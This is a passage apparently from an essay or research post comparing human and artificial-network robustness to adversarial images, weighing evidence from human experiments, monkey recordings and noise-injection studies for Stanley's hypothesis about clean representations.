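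An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and hardly at all once the experiments controlled for superficial cues such as colour and for the choice of possible answers. But *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks could change the category people saw, while those designed with ordinary networks could not.

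### If Stanley is right about brains

People are much harder to fool than artificial networks. If brains also have cleaner representations, this is what the weak reading predicts, but brains differ from networks in many other ways that could explain it. For example, neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding such noise to artificial networks makes them harder to fool but somewhat reduces their ordinary performance.

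The monkey recordings suggest that the link between clean representations and robustness is weaker than it looked. Adversarial training made artificial units slightly less sensitive than the neurons, apparently without the kind of reorganisation that Kumar and colleagues have in mind. Either adversarial training also cleans up representations, or low sensitivity in single units has little to do with how a system organises its concepts.

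The human experiments fit the data-based explanation better than the strong reading. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the bias to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks pick up. A clean representation would not remove these patterns, though it might stop them from outweighing the visible shape. Stanley could answer that brains are closer to a UFR but still have some fracture, which would explain a small bias equally well. This is hard to test because nobody has measured fracture in a brain, but the method of Sonthalia and colleagues might work on neural recordings, since it needs only responses to matched pictures.

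It would also help to know how robust people are. Guo and colleagues propose repeating their monkey experiment with human judgments, using each round of answers to design better perturbations for the next. If this produced nearly invisible changes that reliably made people see the wrong object, the contrast between robust brains and fragile networks would be much weaker evidence for Stanley's idea.
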